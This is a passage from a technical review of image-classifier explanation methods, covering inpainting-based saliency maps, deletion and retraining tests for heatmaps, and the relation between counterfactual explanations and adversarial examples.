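The two measures give conflicting results for occlusion. Agarwal and Nguyen describe the methods as on par in rank correlation because the scores vary so much between images, but the average also fell from 0.452 to 0.332 on a second data set of scenes.

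LIME-G also had characteristic failures. Plain LIME was more stable than LIME-G mainly on birds and other medium-sized objects. In the examples examined, the inpainted images kept a high class probability whatever LIME-G hid. This leaves the linear model with little variation to fit, just as when grey superpixels push most scores towards zero.

### Deletion or preservation

FIDO uses preservation and MP2-G uses deletion, and each team argues that the other's choice suits an inpainter badly.

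Chang and colleagues object that stray patterns satisfy the deletion objective too easily, since the classifier can switch to any other class. Preservation has to keep the score for one particular class high, which is much harder to do by accident. When Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with both objectives, the deletion maps contained more stray marks, especially with a grey fill. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which a mask that changed a photograph almost imperceptibly stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat.

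That mask, however, could make tiny adjustments to individual pixels. In FIDO, each pixel is either kept or replaced by the inpainter, so the optimiser chooses where the fill goes but cannot set its values. The optimiser could still find oddly shaped holes that make the inpainter fail, but this gives it less freedom than adjusting pixels directly. The objection therefore applies most strongly to deletion with crude fills, which is consistent with the larger number of stray marks seen with grey fills.

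Agarwal and Nguyen argue that the inpainter DeepFill-v1 is better suited to deletion than to preservation because it was trained to fill a hole using the surrounding picture. Deletion requires it to replace an object with background, while preservation requires it to invent a whole background from the object alone. They tested both on 50 photographs of birds. DeepFill-v1 produced believable scenery when the bird was removed, but it pasted feathers and beaks into the surroundings when the background was removed. For this inpainter, the results are evidence against Chang and colleagues' earlier speculation that background texture might be easier to generate.

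The pasted feathers make the image look wrong, and they also add evidence for the class. A small visible region can therefore seem sufficient when the classifier is also responding to copies of it. This is a serious problem for FIDO-CA, but it is caused by the inpainter, not the preservation objective. A generator that could invent a neutral background around an object would avoid it.

Agarwal and Nguyen also support deletion by citing localisation errors of 24.03% for MP2-G and 27.9% for FIDO-CA. This comparison is weak evidence. The inpainter cannot explain MP2-G's lower error, since MP2 reaches 24.4% with blur and no inpainter, and the two methods also differ in mask fineness, search procedure and stopping rule.

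The test also favours deletion. When a bird's head and tail are interchangeable cues, only the deletion mask covers both, so its box fits the whole bird better. The scoring procedure matters even more than the objective. FIDO-CA's error was 57.0% when Chang and colleagues thresholded the heatmap at a fixed value of 0.5, and 27.9% when Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best threshold for each method on a separate set of images. The photographs also differed, but the 29-point gap is much larger than any difference between fills.

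Preservation methods can also work without an inpainter. SEAMS, introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026), replaces the hidden pixels with a mixture of two altered copies of the same photograph. One copy is heavily blurred. The other is a "distractor" that the method flips, swirls, recolours and partly cuts out, with new random settings at every step. The blurred copy keeps the rough layout of the scene, and the changing distractor stops the search from relying on leftover colours and textures.

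Trędowicz and colleagues tested the heatmaps by keeping only the top-ranked 10% of pixels and filling in the rest by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, with some noise. A vision transformer still gave the original class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best of nine other methods. A preservation search can therefore find compact evidence without generating realistic content, which removes the objection about invented backgrounds, but the result still depends on the fill. They caution that each region is sufficient only in combination with the mixture used in the search, and a swirled, recoloured dog may still look somewhat like a dog to the classifier.

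### When a plausible fill hides what matters

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and the test hides the dog's head. The body is still visible, so a good inpainter will often paint another head. Say that 7 fills out of 10 restore a head and leave the probability at 0.9, while the other 3 show a dog turned away or a bush in front of it, and the probability drops to 0.2. The average is

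0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The average probability still gives the decision "dog", and the explanation attributes a drop of 0.21 to the head. However, whenever the head was actually missing, the probability fell by 0.70 and the decision changed. The average correctly describes the classifier's expected output when it cannot see the region, but it understates how much the classifier depends on the head.

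A single fill is worse, because it has a 70% chance of restoring the head, which makes the head appear not to matter at all. An inpainter that always returns the most likely content would restore the head every time and so always hide its importance. Drawing ten fills and reporting each result would help. The chance that all ten restore the head is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a reader would usually see that the outputs fall into two groups, which the average alone does not show.

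*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) presents LILI, a version of LIME that uses a newer inpainter called LaMa, which processes the whole image at once and handles large holes well. In a photograph of rose hips, LIME's superpixels left a few red pixels along the edges of the fruit. LaMa used these pixels to rebuild the rose hips that were supposed to be removed. The reconstruction was almost perfect, and the classifier's confidence stayed high.

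Users can enlarge each hole by a chosen number of pixels to remove accidental leftovers of the object around its edge. With a margin of 8 pixels, LaMa painted background where the rose hips had been, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. The margin can't help when the rest of the scene indicates what was hidden, as a dog's body indicates a head.

LILI can succeed where plain colours fail. On a photograph of a sticking plaster, Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing a fill colour, such as the average colour of the superpixel or of its neighbours. None of the resulting heatmaps ranked the plaster first, but LILI's did. Their broader tests explained the predictions of Inception-v3:

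| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Inception Distance (lower = closer to real images) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Best mean saliency metric (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 = same ranking) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation, without a margin | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

LaMa's images are much closer to real photographs by this distance, and DeepFill's are further away than images filled with plain patches of colour. But the comparison is a flawed test of removal because the real images were the same 10,000 photographs that had been altered. An inpainter that restored exactly what the mask had hidden would have a distance of almost zero, so the rose hips rebuilt from a few red pixels would have counted as a success.

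The improvement in the saliency metric is modest. A difference of 0.19 between LILI and LIME means that the ratio of crop area to class probability is typically about 17% lower. The test covered 100 images, whose scores varied by much more than 0.19. Lindl and colleagues tried four margins for LILI and LIME-G but none for LIME. LILI did best with 3 pixels and worst with 8, the margin that had removed the rose hips.

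Lindl and colleagues' stability results contradict those of Agarwal and Nguyen. Over ten runs on each image, plain LIME ranked its top ten superpixels more consistently than either inpainted version. The two studies are not directly comparable, because they divided the images differently and used different fills for plain LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen used uniform grey and compared whole heatmaps, whereas Lindl and colleagues filled each superpixel with its own average colour and compared only the top ten. Lindl and colleagues suspect that inpainting itself adds variation, because the content generated for one removed superpixel depends on which others are removed at the same time. LIME-G may therefore be more stable than plain LIME only when plain LIME uses a uniform grey fill.

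### Removing seals from drone photographs

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used inpainting to examine a working detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The detector draws a box around each seal it finds and gives the box a confidence score. It found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40 in 44 of 76 test images. A segmentation model then traced the seals' outlines, and Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, repainted parts of those 44 images in three ways.

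| Edit | Edited images | Images left without a detected seal |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the seals with ice or water | 44 | 36 (81.8%) |
| Replace the seals with boats | 44 | 26 (59.1%) |
| Keep the seals and replace the background | 660 | 42 (6.4%) |

The text prompt "natural background scene" steers the generator away from painting another seal, so the edit tests what happens when the seal is absent rather than when the hole is filled with its most likely content. This partly avoids the problem of the restored head.

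Removal lowered the average confidence from 0.696 to 0.108. The lower average must count the 36 images without a detection as zeros, because detections required a confidence of at least 0.40. The other eight images kept an average confidence of about 0.59, nearly as high as before. The fill may have resembled a seal, or the detector may have detected a neighbouring animal, since removing one seal sometimes raised its confidence in another.

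Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seal's form and not on its surroundings. The new backgrounds support the claim about surroundings. The team pasted the seals from each of the 44 images into 15 generated settings, including offices and cities, and the detector still found them nearly every time. Most of the failures occurred on beaches, rocks and snow, and on beaches alone the detector missed the seals in 14 of the 44 images. The removals are weaker evidence about form, because deleting an entire seal removes its shape, texture and colour together, and any detector that responds to seals should pass that test.

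The researchers tried to replace seals with boats to show what else the detector labels as a seal. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a convincing boat, and the detector labelled 10 of those boats as seals. The researchers suggest that it confuses the textures and contours of the two. The editing method could also explain the result, because the generator had to fit each boat into a hole with the outline of a seal. The flip rate of 59.1% covers both replacement and removal, since it includes the other 24 edits, in which the seal disappeared but no boat took its place.

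Two edits that looked alike could also give opposite results, with no detection in one and a confidence of 0.45 in the other. The study used the same random seed in every experiment, so its flip rates do not show how often another fill would have changed the outcome. It did not test grey or blurred patches on the same photographs either, so it cannot show how much the realistic fills improved the explanations.

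The choice of inpainter is another source of error. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared four inpainters by eye and found that LaMa, which worked very well for LILI, often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills in their images. One check is to repeat the experiment with a different kind of generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of how people and vision-language models describe scenes, removed the same objects again with an older type of inpainter. The gap between people and models persisted, even though the second inpainter left visible flaws in some images.

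## Scoring heatmaps by removing pixels

Researchers can rarely check a heatmap against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a classifier uses. Instead, they test the heatmap's ranking of the pixels. If the top-ranked pixels matter most, removing them first should make the class probability fall quickly. The deletion score measures how quickly it falls. To compute it, one replaces the pixels in batches, from highest to lowest ranked, and runs the classifier after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of the original class's probability against the share of pixels removed, so lower is better. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the same test under the name pixel flipping. To compute the insertion score, one starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

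The test also has to fill in the removed pixels, so the probability can fall merely because the image looks strange. The heatmaps being scored have the same weakness.

Suppose heatmap A scatters its top pixels all over a dog, while heatmap B concentrates them on the head. The classifier might give "dog" these probabilities:

| Pixels removed | A, grey | B, grey | A, inpainted | B, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
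| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Area** | **0.225** | **0.300** | **0.4375** | **0.3125** |

Each area is the sum of the strips between neighbouring rows. For A with grey, it is 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0/2) = 0.225. A scores better with grey and B scores better with inpainting, although the heatmaps and classifier are the same in both cases. Grey specks all over the dog disrupt the whole picture, but an inpainter can fill in each speck using the pixels around it.

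The inpainted result can be wrong, because the classifier may rely on the pixels that A marks and the inpainter may have restored their content.

### What the fill does to real scores

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured this effect on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The paper scored six heatmap methods and a random ranking using four ways of removing patches. Three replace the patch with other content, and the fourth, attention masking, leaves it out. The table gives the deletion scores for three of the heatmap methods.

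| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, which was hardly distinguishable from chance. The patches were darker than anything in the scans and lowered the classifier's confidence wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the best methods differed from random by 0.176.

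Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. Their results support this more clearly for the methods' gap to a random baseline than for the order of the top two, which swap places by less than the confidence intervals. The study also covers only 116 test scans and a classifier that was right 57% of the time.

A deletion score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a random ranking. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* used random masking for this comparison to expose the flaw in pixel flipping. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) made the same comparison for classifiers of semiconductor wafer maps. A heatmap for a DenseNet, a convolutional network, scored 0.544, worse than the 0.508 for random pixels. For a small vision transformer, a heatmap built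 from its attention weights scored 0.221, better than the 0.480 for random pixels.

### Testing heatmaps made with an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen ran the deletion test on their inpainted versions of occlusion, LIME and MP2. They used 2,000 object photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 scenes from Places365.

| Method | ImageNet: usual fill → inpainted | Places365: usual fill → inpainted |
|---|---|---|
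| Random ranking | 0.2083 | 0.2151 |
| Occlusion | 0.1996 → 0.1769 | 0.2560 → 0.1944 |
| LIME | 0.1355 → 0.1171 | 0.1919 → 0.1582 |
| MP2 | 0.1530 → 0.1311 | 0.1980 → 0.1871 |
| FIDO-CA | 0.1638 (inpainted only) | 0.1987 (inpainted only) |

Inpainting improved every method on both data sets. The test greyed out pixels 1,792 at a time, so any bias from the choice of fill would favour ordinary occlusion and LIME, which also use grey. The improvements are therefore better evidence for inpainting than the tiny gains in localisation, though on ImageNet they are only about 0.02 each. Ordinary occlusion scored barely better than a random ranking on ImageNet and worse than one on Places365. Inpainted LIME scored better than inpainted MP2 on both data sets in Agarwal and Nguyen's table, although they write that inpainted MP2 outperformed all the other methods.

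Chang and colleagues had tested FIDO with a generated fill instead. They took 1,533 correctly classified photographs, removed pixels in the order of each heatmap, and filled the holes with the same inpainter that FIDO-CA uses. They then counted how many pixels they had to remove to lower the log-odds of the class by a given percentage of the drop caused by inpainting the entire image, and FIDO-CA needed the fewest.

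The shared inpainter biases this comparison. If it tends to restore a hidden dog's head, the heatmap gives the head a low score, so the test hides the head late. If the body is still visible at that point, the inpainter restores the head again, and the test misses the heatmap's error. FIDO's search may also have found holes that this inpainter fills badly, and the test would reproduce those bad fills and count their effect as importance.

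Chang and colleagues concede that FIDO-CA may be better adapted to such a test. They point out that FIDO heatmaps made with two other context-based fills, an autoencoder and an average of nearby pixels, also beat those made with grey, blur or noise, so sharing the exact inpainter can't explain the whole advantage. But those two fills also blend into their surroundings, which makes them more like the test's fill than noise is. In Agarwal and Nguyen's grey test on ImageNet, FIDO-CA scored 0.1638 and Meaningful Perturbation, which uses blur, scored 0.1654. The two tests used different photographs and settings, but this near tie is what one would expect if part of FIDO-CA's lead came from the shared inpainter.

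A generated fill can still be useful for testing heatmaps if none of them was made with it. *IBO* (2024) used a diffusion model to replace regions of microscope images with realistic non-cancerous tissue. This produced a ranking of heatmap methods much closer to a reference ranking than other fills did. However, the reference ranked methods by how well their heatmaps overlapped with annotated regions, whether or not the classifier used those regions.

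### Retraining the classifier

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate lost information from strange-looking inputs. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average.
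4. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

The altered images are now ordinary inputs for the new classifier, so a fall in its accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the original ResNet-50 classified 0.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while retrained networks reached 63.53%. Accuracy on intact images was 76.68%, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

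Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. On photographs, three basic gradient methods did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants that combine 15 noisy heatmaps, clearly did better.

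Because ROAR retrains the classifier, it tests a different one from the one the heatmap explains. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) raises this objection, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the data set. For the smile classifier that relies on a copyright tag, a correct heatmap marks the tag. But after the tag is removed, a new classifier can learn from the mouth and stay accurate, so ROAR would give the correct heatmap a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is removed, and they test several levels of removal partly for this reason.

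Retraining also lets the new classifier use the location of the removed pixels as a clue. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good heatmap marks the object, and removing those pixels leaves a grey hole there. The new classifier can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap scores badly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this effect by training a network on only the black-and-white masks of removed pixels from CIFAR-10. For one heatmap method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

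Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

x = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours),

and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the equations are solved together.

Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first should rank heatmap methods similarly. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01. The new fill raised it to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so ROAD leaves retraining out. This cut the time for testing one method from 65 minutes to about half a minute. ROAD therefore measures the original classifier's response to smoothly patched images.

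Agreement between the two orders doesn't show that either is right, and ROAR and ROAD share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared two rankings that ignore the classifier. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. Compact holes destroy more information because scattered pixels can be guessed from their neighbours.

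Blurring a heatmap makes its top-ranked pixels clump together. This can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap containing no information about the classifier can score better than faithful ones. In a version of their example, each image contains two random black or white pixels and is labelled by the colour of the first. Half of the classifiers rely on the first pixel and half on the second, and faithful heatmaps mark whichever one each classifier uses. Classifiers retrained without the marked pixels average 75% accuracy. If the heatmap always marks the first pixel, regardless of the classifier, accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better score.

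Two later tests adapt the classifier without tailoring it to any heatmap. One of them, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, published in 2024, fine-tunes the classifier on images with either no patch or one patch deleted, then deletes one patch at a time in the test. The classifier has therefore been trained on images like those in the test. But the test would fail, as occlusion does, when either of two cues is enough to identify a bird, because deleting one cue leaves the other.

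*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked images. It then removes a random part of the top-ranked pixels, never more than the share masked during fine-tuning. Like ROAR, it tests a changed classifier.

Zheng and colleagues checked the tests by adding more and more noise to a heatmap, so that the correct order was known. For Grad-CAM heatmaps on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions almost exactly backwards when it removed the most important pixels first, with a correlation of 0.99 where the correct value was −1. F-Fidelity reached −0.60, and a perfect −1 on a second data set. A simple preference for smooth masks would have made ROAR favour the less noisy heatmaps, since noise breaks a heatmap up, so that bias can't be its only fault. The check shows whether a test detects added noise, which is easier than ranking several reasonable heatmaps.

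### Tests that ask different questions

Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect fill. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are sufficiency (how little the probability falls when only the marked features remain) and comprehensiveness (how far it falls when they are removed). For the bird with two interchangeable cues, a heatmap that marks only the head scores nearly perfectly on sufficiency and very poorly on comprehensiveness, because the probability stays high whether the head is the only cue left or the one removed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing between such criteria has to justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation.

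Other researchers combine the two directions. Bluecher et al. (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, use a single measure that combines the results of removing the most important features first and removing the least important first, and report consistent rankings across 40 fills. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and searches for the heatmap that maximises the difference. Because that heatmap is optimised for the score, its result is weak evidence that it would do well with another fill. The paper does vary the fill and adds a separate test, the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

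### Painting in the second-ranked class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, object that the usual tests count a change to any class as a success, including a change from a dog to a jigsaw puzzle. Their stratified-inpainting metric requires a change to one plausible class, the classifier's own second choice. For each image it proceeds as follows:

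1. Compute the heatmap for the top class and reduce it to patches of 16 × 16 pixels, because the inpainter, a version of Stable Diffusion, copes badly with isolated pixels.
2. Hide the top-ranked p% of patches, starting at p = 10.
3. Have the inpainter fill them, with the name of the second-ranked class as its prompt.
4. Run the classifier. If its top class is not the second-ranked class, the score for this step is 0.
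5. If it is, compute a new heatmap for that class on the edited image. The score is w, the share of its top p% of patches that lie either in the repainted area or among the top p% for that class in the original image.
6. Repeat for larger p, up to 50%.

If 12 of the new heatmap's 20 top patches were repainted and another 3 already supported the second class, w is 15/20 = 0.75. Averaging over images gives a score for each p, and the area under the curve of these scores is the method's overall score (higher is better). Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because, with more space, the inpainter often adds a second object, which flips the decision regardless of what the heatmap marked.

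The inpainter must also be able to paint the class. To check this, the team generated 20 pictures from each ImageNet class name and kept the class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. This left 661 of the 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG, another convolutional network, and 704 for a vision transformer. The test includes an image only if its second-ranked class is among them, so the metric leaves out many finer distinctions between similar classes.

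To test how well the new metric separates real heatmaps from random ones, Cohen and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the average method and a random map. The gap was 0.49 on ResNet-50, 0.55 on VGG and 0.69 on a cat-or-dog classifier. The best of the older tests (deletion, blur and average colour) reached 0.43, 0.42 and 0.32 on the same classifiers. On the vision transformer, the new metric did about as well as blur and average colour. On the convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new metric ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels had benefited from the unnatural fills.

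Part of the larger gap may come from the weight w. If the control draws a fresh random map for the edited image, only about 19% (1 − 0.9²) of its top patches at the 10% step will fall in the permitted area by chance, so its score at that step would be about 0.19 even if every decision flipped. But a method that always marked the centre of the image would get w = 1 after every flip, because its top patches never move. A flip also shows that the marked region is a good place to paint evidence for the second class, but that region may not have held the evidence for the first.

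Cohen and colleagues also compared their metric with human judgement. For ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, they sampled ten images for each older metric, choosing from those where the old and new metrics scored different heatmaps higher. They then asked 22 people which of the two heatmaps better matched the image and the predicted class. In 656 responses, the participants overwhelmingly chose the heatmap that the new metric scored higher, and they largely agreed with one another (a mean Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

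The team reads this as a sign that heatmaps can be both faithful and plausible to people. But the participants could not see what the classifier had used. For the smile classifier, they would probably have preferred a heatmap highlighting the mouth to a correct one highlighting the tag.

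## Why the smallest change that flips a decision is usually invisible

The closest input that gets a different decision shows how the original would have to change, which a heatmap does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for this input to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they earned £45,000. When the input is a photograph, the same search usually returns an image that looks identical to the original.

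### One search with two names

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. For an input x, a desired output y′ and a distance d, they look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term is the classification loss, which is zero when the classifier gives exactly the desired output. λ multiplies this loss, not the distance, so a larger λ gives more weight to flipping the decision. They solve for x′, then repeatedly raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. They also start from several random points because a single run can get stuck in a local minimum. The different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

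The answer depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues tested a small network that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one strong student, they asked what would have led to a merely average prediction. With the squared Euclidean distance, the exam score fell only from 48.0 to 45.9, but the grade average fell from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6. Once they had scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the answer was an exam score of 33.1 and a grade average of 3.5. The distance they recommend as a starting point is

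d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much variable k typically varies. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares favours solutions that change only a few variables, which are easier to explain.

Computer vision researchers had been running almost the same search since 2014 to make classifiers fail, and called the resulting images adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such an image is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) write both searches as minimising d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). The usual formulation for counterfactual images adds the requirement that x′ be realistic.

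### Why flips are cheap in high dimensions

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Scale them to run from 0 to 1, so that one brightness level is 1/255. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes all the contributions add up:

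change in score = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 150.5ε.

With the opposite signs, the score falls by the same amount. For comparison, the table also gives two changes that are not matched to the weights in this way, assuming every weight is exactly 0.001 or −0.001.

| Change to the image | Size of the change in score |
|---|---|
| One level on every input, signs matched to the weights | 0.59 |
| Eight levels on every input, signs matched to the weights | 4.7 |
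| Eight levels on every input, random signs | typically 0.012 |
| A single input moved from 0 to 1 | 0.001 |

If the original score is 2, the class has a probability of 88%. A shift of eight levels in the wrong direction lowers the score to −2.7 and the probability to 6%, but about 3.4 levels is enough to flip the decision. Few people would notice a shift of that size, especially since its pattern of pluses and minuses looks like fine noise.

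Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its contributions cancel. Brightening the whole image doesn't change the score either if half the weights are positive and half negative. A classifier can therefore look stable under ordinary disturbances even though a very small change in a particular direction would flip its decision.

A search for the smallest change will find that direction. In this example, the matched noise that just flips the decision has a Euclidean length of 5.2. Repainting a dog's muzzle is a change of length 26 if the muzzle covers 5% of the image and each value there changes by 0.3. Even if the new muzzle would also flip the decision, the search returns the noise because it is the smaller change.

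Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far this argument applies to them. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, combine it with another mechanism, exploding gradients, in which a small change to the input grows exponentially as it passes through the layers. This could explain why altering a single pixel sometimes flips a deep network's decision, which cannot happen in the linear example. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes two rival views. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* argues that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and attributes the flips to decision boundaries that lie close to the data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the invisible patterns are useful features of the training images,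 which classifiers use and people ignore.

### What separates a counterfactual from an adversarial example

Since the two searches are formally the same, something else must explain why "a higher income" is informative and a layer of noise is not. Wachter and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance measure, arguing that research on adversarial examples uses measures that favour tiny changes to many variables. Browne and Swift reply with attacks that alter only one pixel, which in most cases is enough to push an image into at least one wrong class. Such a change is as sparse as possible and visible to a person, but it does not explain the decision.

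That rules out pixel sparsity as the criterion, but not every distance. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure distance by the internal features of a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and argue that such a distance can separate the two. Freiesleben had already given a reason to doubt this. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so a distance that matches human judgement should also place them close together. The features of a network that resists invisible changes should do so too, because the network barely reacts to those changes. Zaher and colleagues' search also starts from a real image of the target class and is limited to images a generator can produce, so its results do not show what the distance achieves alone.

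Wachter and colleagues' other criterion is that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world", whereas adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift object that adversarial images can certainly exist, since they still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a printed adversarial image is possible but extremely improbable among ordinary photographs, and Browne and Swift concede that such noise is unlikely to arise by chance. Adversarial flips among realistic images, which Zaher and colleagues cite, are harder to rule out with this criterion.

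Browne and Swift's own answer is semantic content, which a loan applicant's income has and the redness of one pixel lacks. They imagine an explanation based on a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps: if its activation had been 0.87 instead of 0.32, the network would have labelled the image "car" instead of "building". But they acknowledge that most units lack such clear meanings, and mention one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

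Freiesleben tests this criterion on a loan model that has learned to associate pets with repayment. An applicant claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. The number of pets is a meaningful variable, yet she has deceived the model just as an adversarial image would. "With two more pets you would have got the loan" is also a good explanation of how the model works. The same change can be both an attack and an explanation, so semantic content can't distinguish the two. Semantic content may still make a change explanatory, but a search through pixels has no way to compute it.

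According to Freiesleben, the main difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but one could still turn a 3 into the most similar 9 and learn something about the boundary between the two digits.

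The definition works less well for judging explanations. If a classifier wrongly calls a dog a cat, adding invisible noise to the photograph can flip the answer to "dog". The new label is correct, so the image is not adversarial by this definition, but the noise is no more informative than noise that causes an error. Conversely, deleting the copyright tag that the smile classifier relies on makes it mislabel a face that is still smiling. The edited image can therefore count as adversarial, even though it reveals what the classifier uses. Freiesleben accepts that the categories can overlap and that his definition depends on true labels, which may be expensive to obtain or unknown.

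Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual must be the closest possible input that gets a different decision. Otherwise it could include needless changes that the applicant would mistake for causes, such as a switch from female to male in a loan application where gender made no difference. With the usual pixel distances, this rule makes the invisible noise the true counterfactual and excludes the repainted muzzle. He allows that more distant images can still be relevant explanations, and leaves open whether a better distance measure would yield fewer adversarial examples.

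None of these criteria tests for strong decision relevance, that is, whether the features that flipped the decision also drive the classifier's decisions on ordinary images. The remedies instead try to block the directions in which a very small change flips the decision. Many search inside an image generator, but two need only a classifier.

### Penalising changes in the hidden layers

Elliott and colleagues keep the classifier as it is and add a term to the search. They define the margin M(x′) as the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so the decision flips when M falls below zero. They then

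minimise (M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σₗ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²,

where T is a negative target, usually −2, and Cₗ(x) is the output of hidden layer l. Without the middle term, this is an ordinary search for an adversarial example. The middle term, known as a perceptual loss, penalises changes that grow large inside the network. It confines the search to what Elliott and colleagues call the perceptual ball, the set of images whose hidden-layer outputs stay close to those of the original.

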